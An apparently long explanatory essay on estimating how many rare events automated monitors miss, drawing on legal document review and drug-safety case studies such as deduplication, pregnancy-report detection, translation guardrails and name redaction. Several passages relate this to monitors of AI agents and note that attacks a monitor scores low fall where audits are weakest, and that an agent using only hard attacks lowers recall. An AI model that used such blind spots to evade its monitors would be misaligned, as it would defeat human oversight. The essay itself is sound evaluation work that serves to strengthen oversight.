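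Elusion tests also depend on the auditors' labels. If auditors mislabel three of 3,000 harmless items as dangerous, an error rate of 0.1%, the estimate would be 990 misses a day even if the monitor missed nothing. A second opinion on those three items would correct this. It is harder to correct for dangerous items that auditors overlook, and if they overlook half, the bound on misses doubles. Grossman and Cormack warn that reviewers who know how the software classified a document may follow its lead, so auditors should mix flagged and unflagged items and hide the monitor's verdict. Even blinded experts disagree, and Grossman and Cormack put one expert's recall at about 65% when measured against a second expert's independent judgments.

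Reviewers may also read a true alert and dismiss it, and an audit confined to unflagged items will never find that mistake. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical review of five million documents in which reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left the other four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two groups show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

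The article's writer, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who gain from stricter audits of what the other side hands over. But real reviews show large gaps too. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, studied two reviews in an Irish lawsuit. In the comparisons that ACEDS quotes, elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the worst case, the elusion test gave 91% and a sample of all groups gave 55%. ACEDS also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test gave 100% and a blinded expert's review of a random sample gave 64%. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the study covered 45,004 documents, and a 24-person team worked alongside the software. Most of the lost recall came from reviewers who rejected relevant documents the software had shown them.

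Courts have not settled on one standard. According to ACEDS, judges in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices ruled that auditing only the unread documents was not enough and required samples from every group. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court declined to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific fault in what LinkedIn produced.

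Dismissed alerts are a good place to begin an audit of the million-item stream. If reviewers wrongly dismiss three of the nine true alerts a day, those three are among about 10,000 dismissed alerts, while the monitor's one miss is among 990,000 unflagged items. Auditors would find about 300 times as many dangerous items per hour in the dismissed alerts as in the unflagged items. They would also learn that the system as a whole catches 60% of target events, although the monitor flags 90%.

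### Sampling the likeliest misses

The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide for lawyers, suggests a default of 6,000 documents for auditing what a keyword search left out. It concedes that at extremely low prevalence no manageable sample may be large enough, and that lawyers then need other evidence. One option is to use the monitor's scores to decide where to look. Auditors divide the unflagged items into score bands, sample each band separately and scale up what they find:

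estimated misses = Σ (items in band × dangerous items in sample / sample size)

Suppose that 100 days of the stream contain 100 million items, including 1,000 target events, and the monitor catches 900 of them. Of the 100 it misses, 80 are among the 20,000 items that scored just below the threshold, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 99 million. If auditors read 5,000 items from each group, they should find about 20 missed events near the threshold, which scale up to 80, and almost certainly none elsewhere. They would then estimate recall at 900 out of 980, or 92%, close to the true 90%. If they had instead drawn 10,000 items at random from all the unflagged items, they would have had a 1% chance of finding any missed event.

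The estimate is good, but it comes with almost no guarantee. Even if auditors find no misses in 5,000 items from the lower band, there could still be as many as 59,400 there, and recall could be as low as 1.5%. Score bands help auditors find events the monitor nearly caught. But if the monitor gives some kind of attack the same low score as ordinary work, those attacks fall in the band where the audit is weakest. Auditors can also form bands from the verdicts of several systems, as the organisers of the document-search contest did. An item that one system passes may then still land in a well-sampled band because another system flagged it.

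Importance sampling applies the same idea item by item. Auditors choose suspicious items with a higher probability, then give each labelled item a weight to undo the distortion. If the weight is one divided by the item's chance of selection, an item chosen with probability one in ten counts for ten:

recall = total weight of caught events / total weight of all target events found

On the same 100 days, reviewers have already read every alert, so the 900 caught events each have a weight of one. Auditors now select items near the threshold with probability one in ten, and all other unflagged items with probability one in 10,000. They read about 12,000 items and find about eight misses near the threshold, which count for 80. Their estimate is again 92%. But there is about a one in 500 chance that the sample includes one of the 20 low-scoring misses, which would count for 10,000 and lower the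 estimate to 8%. These errors would balance out over very many audits. An organisation that runs only one will nearly always get a reassuring figure, and occasionally an alarming one. It can't tell from either figure how many low-scoring events there are.

Marchant and Rubinstein improve on fixed sampling probabilities by updating them as labels arrive, so that auditors sample more from the regions where labels are most informative. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on six of seven test problems. However, the updates depend on the events already found, so an unfamiliar kind of attack that never enters the sample has no effect on where auditors look next. Every item also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that auditors never sample.

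### Estimating misses from the overlap of two monitors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two monitors that read the same stream can stand in for the two catches. If one finds n₁ target events, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one monitor finds nine events, another finds eight, and seven of those events are found by both. The estimated total is 9 × 8 / 7, or about 10.3 events. Together the monitors found ten, so they probably missed very little. The first monitor's estimated recall is 87.5%, because it caught seven of the eight events that the second one found.

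This capture-recapture method requires little labelling, because reviewers read only the flagged items and not the other 980,000 or so. But it relies on the two monitors missing events independently, and they may well not. Suppose the stream contained 20 events, ten of them of a kind that neither monitor detects. The counts would still be nine, eight and seven, and the estimated total would still be 10.3, but the better monitor's true recall would be 45%, about half the estimated recall. The method can also overestimate the total if the monitors specialise in different kinds of events, because their overlap is then small.

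Some estimators allow for some events being harder to detect than others. One by the statistician Anne Chao adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of events found, where f₁ is the number that exactly one monitor found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. If five monitors find 40 events between them, with 12 found by exactly one monitor and six by exactly two, the estimated total is 40 + 144/12, or 52. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports good results from using this approach to help decide when reviewers could stop in simulated document reviews. However, when some events are harder to detect, Chao's formula tends to give a lower limit for the total and so an upper limit for recall, while an organisation that must not miss anything needs a lower limit for recall.

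Capture-recapture is therefore better at showing that monitors miss many events than at showing that they miss few. If two monitors look for the same thing but catch mostly different cases, that is strong evidence that both miss a lot, whereas a large overlap may only mean that they miss the same kinds of cases.

### What an enriched test set measures

Most developers avoid searching for rare events by building an enriched test set, which contains far more target events than real use would. This is the only practical way to get 300 target events, but it changes what the results mean.

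Adding target events to a test set raises a monitor's measured precision, even if the monitor itself stays the same. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 harmless items and catches 90% of target events. If testers add ten events, 9 of its 109 flags are correct, a precision of 8%. With 100 events, precision is 47%, and with 1,000 it is 90%. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* shows this effect in models that predict low blood sugar in people with diabetes. In real use, about 4% of cases were events. When the same models were tested on a subset in which half the cases were events, the scores that depend on precision rose markedly, while recall hardly changed. Testers who know the real prevalence can use Bayes' rule to correct the precision.

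Recall is a harder problem. It does not depend on how many events the set contains, but it does depend on which ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of easy events and 50% of hard ones:

recall = share of easy events × 95% + share of hard events × 50%

If a monitor catches 95% of easy events and 50% of hard ones, and real events are half easy and half hard, its recall is 72.5%. If nine-tenths of the events in the test set are easy, measured recall is 90.5%. Adding more events in the same mix does not correct the error. With 1,000 of them, the exact 95% lower confidence bound on recall would be about 89%, because the bound accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that the test events resemble the real ones.

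Test sets tend to include too many easy events because of how people collect them. CIOMS notes that when developers find target events with shortcuts such as keyword searches, the events that are hard for the model are less likely to get into the set. Norén and colleagues list the lack of difficult examples among the main pitfalls in testing for rare events. In the worst case, the examples come from the monitor's own past alerts, and it will score close to 100% because it has already caught them. Sets of known incidents are biased in the same way, though less severely, since somebody noticed each incident. Test cases that staff invent and plant are only as hard as the staff can make them.

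If testers knew the real mix of easy and hard events, they could weight the two recall figures accordingly. They can't reliably infer that mix from the monitor's alerts. In the even mix above, about two-thirds of the events the monitor flags are easy, because it misses half of the hard ones. A random sample of the stream would show the true mix, but testers would have to label millions of items.

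Reporting recall separately for each kind of event helps if there are enough events of each kind. Showing 99% recall on each of ten kinds of attack takes about 3,000 events, 300 of each kind, with no misses. The separate figures matter most when an agent can choose its method. Against an agent that uses only hard attacks, the monitor's recall is 50%, regardless of the mix of attacks in the test set.

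## Test sets in drug safety: finding rare reports and duplicates

Recall measured on a test set is reliable only to the extent that the set's target events resemble real ones, so it matters how the testers found those events. Some of the best-documented attempts to find them come from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase, the WHO's global database of case reports. In January 2026 VigiBase held 44 million reports from 160 countries.

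Norén and colleagues, who work at the centre, use three of these attempts as case studies in their guide to judging AI on rare events. The guide covers how to frame the problem, design the test set, choose statistics for low prevalence, check robustness, and fit the software into people's work. It applies to hand-written rules as well as language models and includes a checklist for organisations that buy or build such software. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, gives similar advice for laboratory medicine. It discusses rare errors, such as putting one patient's blood in a tube with another's name, and recommends measuring precision, the miss rate, the number of alerts per batch of specimens, and the time people spend reviewing them.

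Norén and colleagues also propose "structured case-level examination", in which people read individual cases to complement the statistics. Suppose one monitor misses a random fifth of target events and another misses every event reported in Portuguese, also a fifth of the total. Both have 80% recall, so someone would have to read the missed events to notice the difference. The case studies on pregnancy reports and duplicates include this kind of reading. The third case study is about software that removes people's names from reports.

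### Pregnancy reports

Little is known about a medicine's safety in pregnancy when it first goes on sale, so later case reports are especially useful. But the international format for case reports has no field to show that a report concerns a pregnancy, so researchers have to find these reports some other way.

Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* describes a set of rules the centre wrote to find reports about pregnancies. The rules first exclude reports that are unlikely to concern a pregnancy, then flag any remaining report that meets at least one of several criteria. They use only the structured fields, not the narrative. By design, they do not flag reports about patients over 50 or about exposure through the father or breastfeeding.

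The evaluators used different samples for precision and recall. For precision, they ran the rules on 30,000 random reports and read only the 344 that the rules flagged. Of these, 316 concerned a pregnancy, a precision of 92%.

To measure recall, annotators had to read every report in a sample, flagged or not. They raised the share of pregnancy reports by leaving out reports about anyone aged 45 or older and males aged 18 or older, then read the remaining 7,874. Of these, 253 (3.2%) concerned a pregnancy. The share in the random sample was probably about 1.4%, so finding 253 pregnancy reports there would have meant reading around 18,000 reports.

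The rules found 75% of the 253, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 80%. The evaluators compared them with a standard list of pregnancy-related terms, which found 62% and had a precision of 74%.

Filtering by age and sex is a fairly safe way to enrich a test set, because it keeps oddly worded reports that a keyword search would be more likely to miss. It does lose some hard cases. The rules are supposed to cover women up to the age of 50, but the test included nobody over 44. It also left out any pregnant woman whose report wrongly gave her sex as male and her age as 30. These reports are probably too few to change the overall figure much, but recall for women in their late forties is unknown.

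The evaluators found that most misses occurred because the database had not translated certain pregnancy terms into MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for case reports. The next most common cause was reports that mentioned the pregnancy only in the narrative. False alarms came mainly from treatments given after birth, events that are not specific to pregnancy, and coding mistakes.

Better translation of terms would fix many of the misses without any change to the rules, but catching the rest would require software that reads narratives. Recall was 91% among reports in the international electronic format, E2B, so it must have been below 75% among the others. A researcher studying a drug whose reports mostly arrive in other formats should therefore expect to miss more than a quarter of the pregnancies.

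European regulators had the same problem with EudraVigilance, the European database, and *Identification of Pregnancy Adverse Drug Reactions in Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2024) presents a separate algorithm for that database. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since added the algorithm to its official guidance, and an appendix to its *Guideline on Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (GVP)* (2026) describes the variables and gives the reasons for including or excluding them. Outsiders can use this information to work out which kinds of reports the algorithm cannot catch, but they would still need a labelled sample to learn how many such reports there are.

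### Where the known duplicates came from

Duplicates are far rarer than pregnancy reports, because each item to be checked is a pair of reports. In CIOMS's example of a million reports, one pair in ten million was a duplicate. The proportion falls as a database grows, because doubling the number of reports roughly doubles the number of duplicates but quadruples the number of pairs. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, ran their software on 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports from VigiBase and found 54 duplicates, or about one in 380 million. Among pairs of vaccine reports, the rate was one in 35 million. The true rates are somewhat higher, because these counts include only the duplicates that the software caught.

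The software is a new version of vigiMatch, which the centre has used for over a decade. It compares two reports on the patient's age and sex, the dates, the drugs and the adverse events. A match on a rarely reported drug raises the pair's score more than a match on paracetamol, and a mismatch lowers it. A simple classifier adds up the score and flags the pair as possible duplicates if the total is above a threshold. The old version used worldwide frequencies for each drug and event, and a single date from each report. The new one uses frequencies from the reports' country and also extracts dates from the narrative.

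Duplicates are too rare to collect for a test by labelling random pairs. The centre already had 282 known duplicate pairs, and during development Barrett and colleagues labelled another 1,535 pairs, some duplicates and some not. They found many of these 1,535 pairs by running the old software or an early version of the new one. A duplicate that both missed was unlikely to get into the collection that way. Barrett and colleagues concede that some bias in labelled data is inevitable when duplicates are this rare.

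They therefore measured recall on lists of duplicates from four national organisations and did not train the software on any of them. They used half of each list for checks during development and the other half for the final test. The duplicates on each list were first noticed in different ways, so different kinds are likely to be missing from each.

| Source of the list | Drug pairs | Vaccine pairs | How the duplicates were found | Duplicates likely to be missing |
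|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, first list | 131 | 0 | Two reviewers labelled reports in 12 case series | Pairs that both reviewers overlooked |
| FDA, second list | 555 | 0 | The FDA's own software found them and one reviewer confirmed them | Pairs that the FDA's software missed |
| Dutch, Spanish and British organisations | 10,113 | 325 | Nearly all through a field that gives a report's earlier identification number | Separate reports of one episode, with no shared number |

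Identification numbers can identify difficult duplicates, because two reports can share a number even if their ages, dates and drugs disagree. The list therefore does not depend on how similar the reports look. But a shared number usually means that one organisation passed a report on to another, and the copy may well be close to the original. If a nurse and a doctor each report the same patient's jaundice in their own words, the two reports have no earlier number in common. Such duplicates are probably harder to detect than forwarded copies, and rarer in the test set than in VigiBase.

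The new software also uses a shared number as one of its clues. Only about 65,000 pairs in VigiBase share a number, but most pairs on the Dutch, Spanish and British lists do, so the test could have made the software look much better than it is in ordinary use. Barrett and colleagues therefore measured recall again without this clue. The new drug model still had higher recall than the old one on every list.

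### Recall from 40% to 86%

Recall for drug reports ranged from 40% to 86%, depending on the list, compared with 24% to 53% for the old version. For vaccine reports it was between 80% and 85%. The old version's recall was poor partly because the centre had set its threshold at the average score of known duplicates, which means the software would reject about half of them.

Recall for drug reports varies too widely across the lists for a single figure to be useful. An average would depend mostly on how many pairs each organisation supplied, and the British list alone has about two-thirds of the drug pairs.

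Some of the misses were unavoidable because national organisations often leave details out of the anonymised copies they send to VigiBase. Their lists therefore contain confirmed duplicates that even a person could not recognise from the VigiBase records. A few of the FDA pairs may also be wrong, because different countries use similar numbers for their reports. Both problems make measured recall understate the software's performance. However, anyone counting patients still counts the people in missed duplicates twice, so the low figure is the relevant one for them.

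Other duplicates never receive a score because, to save time, the software compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and at least one broad category of adverse event. If one of two duplicate reports lists the wrong drug, the software may never compare them. An organisation could estimate how many duplicates this shortcut misses by counting the pairs on the external lists that do not meet this condition.

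To measure precision, Barrett and colleagues fed random pairs of reports to each model until it had flagged 100, which a doctor on the team then labelled. For drugs, the new software's precision was 54% and the old version's was 41%. For vaccines, the new software's precision was 92%. With only 100 flagged pairs, the 54% could plausibly be from 44% to 64%. The labels are also uncertain. A second team member labelled the same pairs, and the agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

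The software wrongly flagged 46 of those 20.5 billion pairs of drug reports, a false positive rate of about two in a billion, but almost half of the pairs it flagged were not duplicates. At the same false positive rate, comparing all 27 million drug reports in the study with one another would produce about 800,000 false matches. Many of the false matches in the sample paired reports that were related in some other way. That makes the errors easier to understand, but someone relying on the flags could still delete a report that was not a duplicate.

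### When a good average hides a bad country

Barrett and colleagues also ran both versions on every pair of reports from each of three countries, then checked 15 flagged pairs for each version in each country. They chose two African countries where the old version was known to raise many false alarms, and one European country for comparison.

| Country | Reports | Removed by old version | True duplicates in 15 flagged pairs, old | Removed by new version | True duplicates in 15 flagged pairs, new |
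|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African country A | 19,042 | 5,679 | 0 | 286 | 6 |
| African country B | 4,363 | 860 | 0 | 120 | 13 |
| European country | 1,004 | 28 | 8 | 17 | 6 |

The old version would have removed 30% of country A's reports as duplicates, but the doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates. Because the sample is small, precision in country A could still have been as high as 18% by the exact bound, which is less than half of the 41% measured worldwide.

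The main cause seems to be the use of worldwide frequencies. A drug that is rare in VigiBase may be common in one country, where thousands of people receive it in the same public health campaign. Reports about different patients then match on a supposedly rare drug, a similar date and a similar age. The old version also raised the match score when two reports came from a country that files few of them. *Deduplication through vigiMatch*, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's user guide, still advises caution with reports from mass campaigns, such as tuberculosis treatment programmes. It also stresses that the software finds only suspected duplicates.

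These false alarms could cause an analyst to miss a real side effect in country A, because excluding suspected duplicates before looking for new side effects may leave too few reports to notice it. A recall test for duplicates will not detect this, since it only measures how many of the true duplicates the software finds. The centre limits the damage by grouping reports only if every pair in the group is a suspected duplicate, and it keeps the most complete report from each group.

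Barrett and colleagues conclude that the new version is better in every way they measured. The European country may be an exception. There, 8 of the 15 pairs the old version flagged were true duplicates, compared with only 6 of the pairs the new version flagged, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Their evidence is still unusually good for the field. They cite a recent review of 25 papers on duplicate detection in drug safety databases, and most of those papers did not explain their methods or report how well they worked.

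Human decisions from daily work are not a reliable substitute for a labelled test set. In an earlier evaluation, the old version found duplicates that national authorities' rule-based software had missed. It also found some that the software had flagged but that human assessors, overwhelmed by false alarms, had dismissed. If the evaluators had treated those past decisions as correct, they would have marked some of the old version's right answers as errors.

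Finally, the team read individual cases from every category of correct and incorrect result. The new version tended to fail on unusual pairs, such as reports of two different patients with a long list of adverse events in common. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a second classifier to separate true duplicates from reports that are merely related, and mention language models as a candidate. The first classifier would compare about a billion pairs per second, and the second classifier would process only the pairs flagged by the first.

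### Perfect precision on device reports

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. A small number concern devices that use machine learning, and researchers have trained classifiers to find these reports. They built four versions, which used the report's text alone, the text and the device's brand name, the text and the device's generic type, or all three. The version using text and generic type worked best, with an F1 score of 85% on the researchers' own test set and a precision of 100% on an external one.

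Readers can infer little about recall from either figure. An F1 score of 85% is compatible with any recall from 74% to 100%, depending on the precision. The 100% precision on the external set means that every flagged report was a true one, but a classifier that flagged only the most obvious report in the database would also have 100% precision.

Three of the classifiers found all the same true reports in the external set, and the researchers took this as a sign that the combined results could be used directly for monitoring. By the capture-recapture formula, complete overlap would mean that the classifiers had missed nothing. But they learned from much of the same text, so they are likely to miss the same reports. For example, a nurse may write that a heart monitor failed to sound an alarm without knowing that the alarm depends on machine learning. All of the classifiers could miss that report,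 even though a safety team would want to see it.

### Sorting reports for experts to read

Some software only decides what experts read first, as in the Swedish medicines agency's triage of incoming reports. If experts eventually read everything, a mistake only delays when they see a report, so the useful measure is how long a serious report waits. If there is too much for experts to finish, they never read the items at the bottom of the list, which has the same effect as not flagging them.

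Noseda, Müller and colleagues write in *Improving the detection of adverse drug reactions in hospital discharge summaries* that these summaries often describe suspected side effects, but only in free text, and that there are too many to screen by hand. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, presented their model in its newsletter in 2026. The model ranks summaries by how likely they are to describe a side effect, using which words appear in the text but not their order. The plan is to show experts the highest-ranked summaries each day, with the most relevant passages highlighted, and to use their feedback to recalibrate the model.

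That feedback will come only from summaries the model already ranks highly. If a doctor describes a reaction in unfamiliar words, the model may rank the summary too low for an expert to read and correct the error. Over time, the labelled collection would grow without gaining many hard cases. Adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked summaries to each day's reading would help, although most of them would contain nothing of interest.

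### High agreement when most answers are the same

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) addresses a later step, judging whether a drug caused an event. The researchers built a system of four AI agents to help with the Naranjo scale, a list of ten scored questions about a suspected reaction. They tested it on 215 FDA reports containing 1,562 drug-event combinations. A junior assessor scored each combination, and a senior expert reviewed the scores.

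Scores produced with the system's help agreed with the experts' scores 96.8% of the time on the question about timing, and also 96.8% of the time on the question about objective evidence. The results look equally good until one corrects for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.92 for objective evidence but only 0.49 for timing. Working backwards from these figures gives chance agreement of about 60% for objective evidence and 94% for timing. Nearly every combination must have had the same answer on timing, so a system that always gave that answer would have agreed with the experts about 94% of the time while getting every unusual case wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events for the same reason.

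The test's design may have raised agreement further. The junior assessor who drafted the expert scores also turned the agents' reasoning into scores, so some of that assessor's own judgment could be on both sides of the comparison. The experts and the agents also worked from summaries generated from the structured fields, so neither could use a clue that appeared only in the original narrative.

Lopez and colleagues then tested whether showing the system similar cases that experts had already scored improved its answers. Agreement on objective evidence rose from 18% to 100%, but they tested only 60 combinations, chosen because the system had got at least one of three questions wrong on its first attempt. A set chosen this way has many errors to correct and relatively few right answers that could become wrong. They do not claim that the 60 are representative, and they could not confirm from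 the saved files that all the improved scores came from the original run.

### Known side effects and new ones

A more basic problem with test sets for programs that search for new side effects is that the surest examples are already well known. In the title of a 2014 paper, Norén and three co-authors likened the choice of training ground to one between a zoo and the savannah. A well-established side effect is a convenient test case because nobody disputes the label, but it is easier to find than a new one.

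Once a side effect is discovered, doctors report it more often and in more similar words. Suppose a drug damages the liver, and in its first three years doctors send in 12 reports. Some mention jaundice, others an abnormal blood test, and a few only tiredness. A regulator then issues a warning. Over the next three years, doctors who now know what to look for send 300 reports, most of them using the term in the warning. A program tested on the full database has 312 reports to work with, many of them worded alike, but it would have had only the first 12 before the warning, when it could have been useful.

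Known side effects are also documented outside the case reports. In the system that Lopez and colleagues built, one agent checks whether the drug's label already lists the event, and another retrieves up to three medical articles about the drug and the event. Both are likely to find good evidence for an established reaction. A new reaction will not be on the label and may not appear in any articles, so the system has to rely on the case itself. A high score on established reactions therefore does not show how well the system would assess new ones.

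Testers can remove some of this advantage by backdating. They choose side effects that regulators have since confirmed, delete all data from after the first suspicion became public, and check whether the program would have raised an alarm. In the example, they would keep the 12 reports and discard the 300. Backdating is harder with a language model, because its training data may have described the side effect. Deleting reports from the database does not undo that training, so testers would need side effects that came to light after the training data ends. Few side effects are that recent, and some suspicions that recent will turn out to be false.

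Even a carefully backdated test set contains only side effects that somebody eventually noticed. It leaves out those that the present system of reports and experts never picks up, though a new method might be most valuable for finding them. *Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape* (2026), a systematic review, lists poor detection of rare reactions among the recurring technical problems in the studies it covers. Developers of monitors for AI agents have much the same problem when they test on published attacks, which may be described in the training data of both the monitor and the agent.

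## Test sets in drug safety: errors that must never occur

Recall counts every miss equally, which suits some tasks better than others. CIOMS does not expect software to find every duplicate in a very large database, because a missed duplicate has little or no effect on patient safety. An invented drug name in a case report is much more serious, because a safety team could investigate the wrong medicine.

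In health services, a never event is an error so serious and so preventable that barriers should stop it from happening even once. Examples include dosing errors and severe allergic reactions to a drug the patient should not have received. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models that process case reports. Most of the team worked for the drug company GSK, which paid for the study.

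### Translating Japanese case reports

GSK receives many case reports in Japanese, and its safety experts analyse them in English. Hakim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 131,000 of the company's reports in four languages, each paired with an English version from a contractor. The model reads a Japanese report, including its structured fields, and writes an English narrative.

Drug safety experts checked 210 of the model's translations. They found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in 127 (60%) and a wrong or missing adverse event or outcome in 149 (71%), and they judged only 73 (35%) clinically accurate. The results were much better in an earlier pilot of 20 translations, where 16 were acceptable and only two contained drug errors. The model is small and now old, so these error rates are a poor guide to current translation software, but the translations contained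 many errors on which to test the guardrails.

A guardrail is a separate check that blocks or flags a model's output when it breaks a set rule. Hakim and colleagues distinguish hard guardrails, which give a yes-or-no answer, from soft ones, which estimate how likely an error is. They built one hard guardrail that checks names and two soft ones, one that checks whole documents and one that checks single words.

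The document check looks for submissions that are not case reports before they are translated. The software averages the model's internal representations of a document's tokens into one list of numbers, then measures its distance to the most similar reports in the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software can discard the document or pass it to a person.

The name check, which is the hard guardrail, uses the company's drug dictionary to find drug names in the Japanese report and the English translation, then compares the two lists. The dictionary links brand names to generic ones, so a brand name in one text can match a generic name in the other. If a drug appears in only one of the texts, the model has probably lost, mistranslated or invented a name. The planned system would then take the case out of normal processing for a person or another program to correct. A similar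 check uses the medical dictionary MedDRA to compare adverse events.

The word check measures how unsure the model was about each token it wrote. Before writing a token, the model gives every possible token a probability p, and the software calculates the entropy of those probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy is 0.08 if the model gives one token a 99% chance and another 1%, and it rises to 1 if the model gives each 50%. The software highlights the most uncertain tokens for a reviewer but doesn't block any of them.

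### What the guardrails caught and missed

Hakim and colleagues tested the document check on 80 real reports and 25 other documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. Its AUROC was 0.80, so a real report would look more unusual than one of the other documents about one time in five. That is too often for the software to discard documents automatically. A report of a new kind of harm may look unlike anything in the training data, and losing it would be far worse than spending a few minutes on an irrelevant document.

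They tested the name check on 20 cases drawn at random from the 210, and it flagged every drug name that the model had invented. That result is weak on its own, because even if all 20 cases contained an invented name, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The design gives a much stronger guarantee, because the check always flags a drug name in the translation if the name is in the dictionary and the software finds no match in the Japanese report, however rare or plausible the error.

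The guarantee covers only errors that fit the rule. The dictionary does not contain misspelt names, so if a translation spells a drug correctly in one place and wrongly in another, the correct spelling matches the Japanese and the error passes. The check would also miss a translation that swapped the roles of two drugs, because both names would still appear in both texts. For instance, the translation could blame an antibiotic for bleeding that the doctor had attributed to warfarin.

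The adverse event check is likely to raise many false alarms, because it often failed to find matches even in the contractor's human translations, possibly because adverse events contain more ordinary words than drug names do. Hakim and colleagues do not report what share of translations the guardrails would hold back. The share would probably be large, since the model makes so many errors, and a company would save little labour if most translations were held back.

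The most worrying result came from the word check, where translations that experts judged clinically accurate had higher average uncertainty than inaccurate ones. The model seems to have been more confident when it was wrong. Hakim and colleagues still think the highlights could guide reviewers within a translation, but a reviewer who first checked the translations with the highest average uncertainty would start with the more accurate ones.

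Hakim and colleagues also give a reason to run hard guardrails before human review. A reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember it as real.

### Removing people's names

The name check works because a dictionary can list most drugs. Patients' names are harder to detect this way because no dictionary lists them all, and some surnames also appear in medical terms. "Johnson" refers to a person in "Mr Johnson" but is part of a disease's name in "Stevens-Johnson syndrome". Software that removes people's names from narratives therefore has to rely on statistical judgments based on context.

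Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to redact names from reports of suspected side effects sent to the UK's Yellow Card scheme (*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*). They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on hospital records and Yellow Card narratives. For the test, annotators marked every name in 5,042 other narratives chosen at random. Only 71 contained a name. Together they had 179 name tokens (here, whole words or initials), about one in every 1,500 tokens.

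The classifier caught 155 of the 179, a recall of 87%, and its precision was 55%. Recall was 94% for tokens longer than three characters and 75% for shorter ones, such as initials.

A test on hospital records alone would have been badly misleading. A version trained only on hospital records found 98% of the names in other records from the same collection, but only 66% in Yellow Card narratives. Nearly all the extra misses were short tokens, of which it found 21%. Precision fell from 99% to 59%, partly because names were more than 20 times as common in the hospital records.

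### From a full name to "AF"

After redaction, 13 of the 71 narratives still contained at least part of a name. An expert read all 13 and concluded that one identified a person directly, two could identify someone in combination with other details, and ten were unlikely to identify anyone. In three of the 13, the name may not have been a real one. One of these was "Person A", which the annotators had labelled as a name as a precaution.

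CIOMS gives two examples of how much misses can differ. If the software leaves in a full name after "Mr", users may stop trusting it even if its recall is excellent, because the error looks so simple. If it leaves in "AF", even an expert may be unable to tell whether the letters are someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Recall counts each as one miss. Norén and colleagues, whose guide uses this study as a case study, recommend taking the consequences of errors into account. On that basis, the one directly identifying name probably matters more than the ten harmless leaks together.

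That name was of Indian origin, so Meldau and colleagues checked whether the classifier did worse on Indian names. They put other names, several of them Indian, into the same narrative, and it caught every one in full except "John Smith", where it masked only "Smith". It also caught the original name when they moved it to a different narrative. The miss seems to have come from that name in that context, although the test set had too few names to rule out a broader pattern. Reading the drug name rule is enough to predict that it will pass some misspellings, but nobody could have predicted this miss by inspecting the classifier.

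Meldau and colleagues also tried adding hand-written rules, such as masking up to three words after "Dr". The rules caught a surname that the classifier had missed, but overall they caught only two or three more name tokens and wrongly masked more than 300 other tokens, which lowered precision from 55% to 26%. Wrong masking can remove useful clinical information, as the classifier did in about one narrative in 160 even without the rules. Meldau and colleagues still think similar rules may be necessary, because users lose trust in software that makes obvious mistakes.

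### What "never" can mean for a classifier

At a rate of one directly identifying leak in 5,042 narratives, about 25 of the 124,420 narratives the scheme had received through its website and apps by late November 2020 would directly identify someone. That estimate is based on a single leak, so the true number could be over 100. By the rule of three, showing that the expected number was below one would take about 370,000 narratives without a leak, three times as many as the scheme had received.

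Only a threshold that masks every word would guarantee no misses, so an organisation can instead try to make each miss less harmful. Meldau and colleagues consider their classifier good enough for routine use if the narratives go only to trusted organisations working on drug safety. They also discuss replacing names with invented ones, so that a reader cannot tell which names are real, but they expect this to worry readers and be hard to explain.

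Reviewers could also read every narrative in which the classifier suspects a name, about 3% of the total. Meldau and colleagues suggest this because names tend to occur together, so one that the classifier catches can lead a reviewer to one that it missed. But in eight of the 13 narratives with leaks, the classifier caught no names. A reviewer would see those eight only if the classifier had mistaken another word in them for a name.

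People can also check every output. CIOMS describes a drug company whose contractor has used AI to translate case reports since 2021, with a human translator checking every translation. Fewer than 10% now need correction, and the team is considering checking only a sample. Sampling would let the team estimate how often errors occur, but it would not catch errors in the unchecked translations. If one of those errors could be a never event, the low correction rate does not justify checking only a sample.

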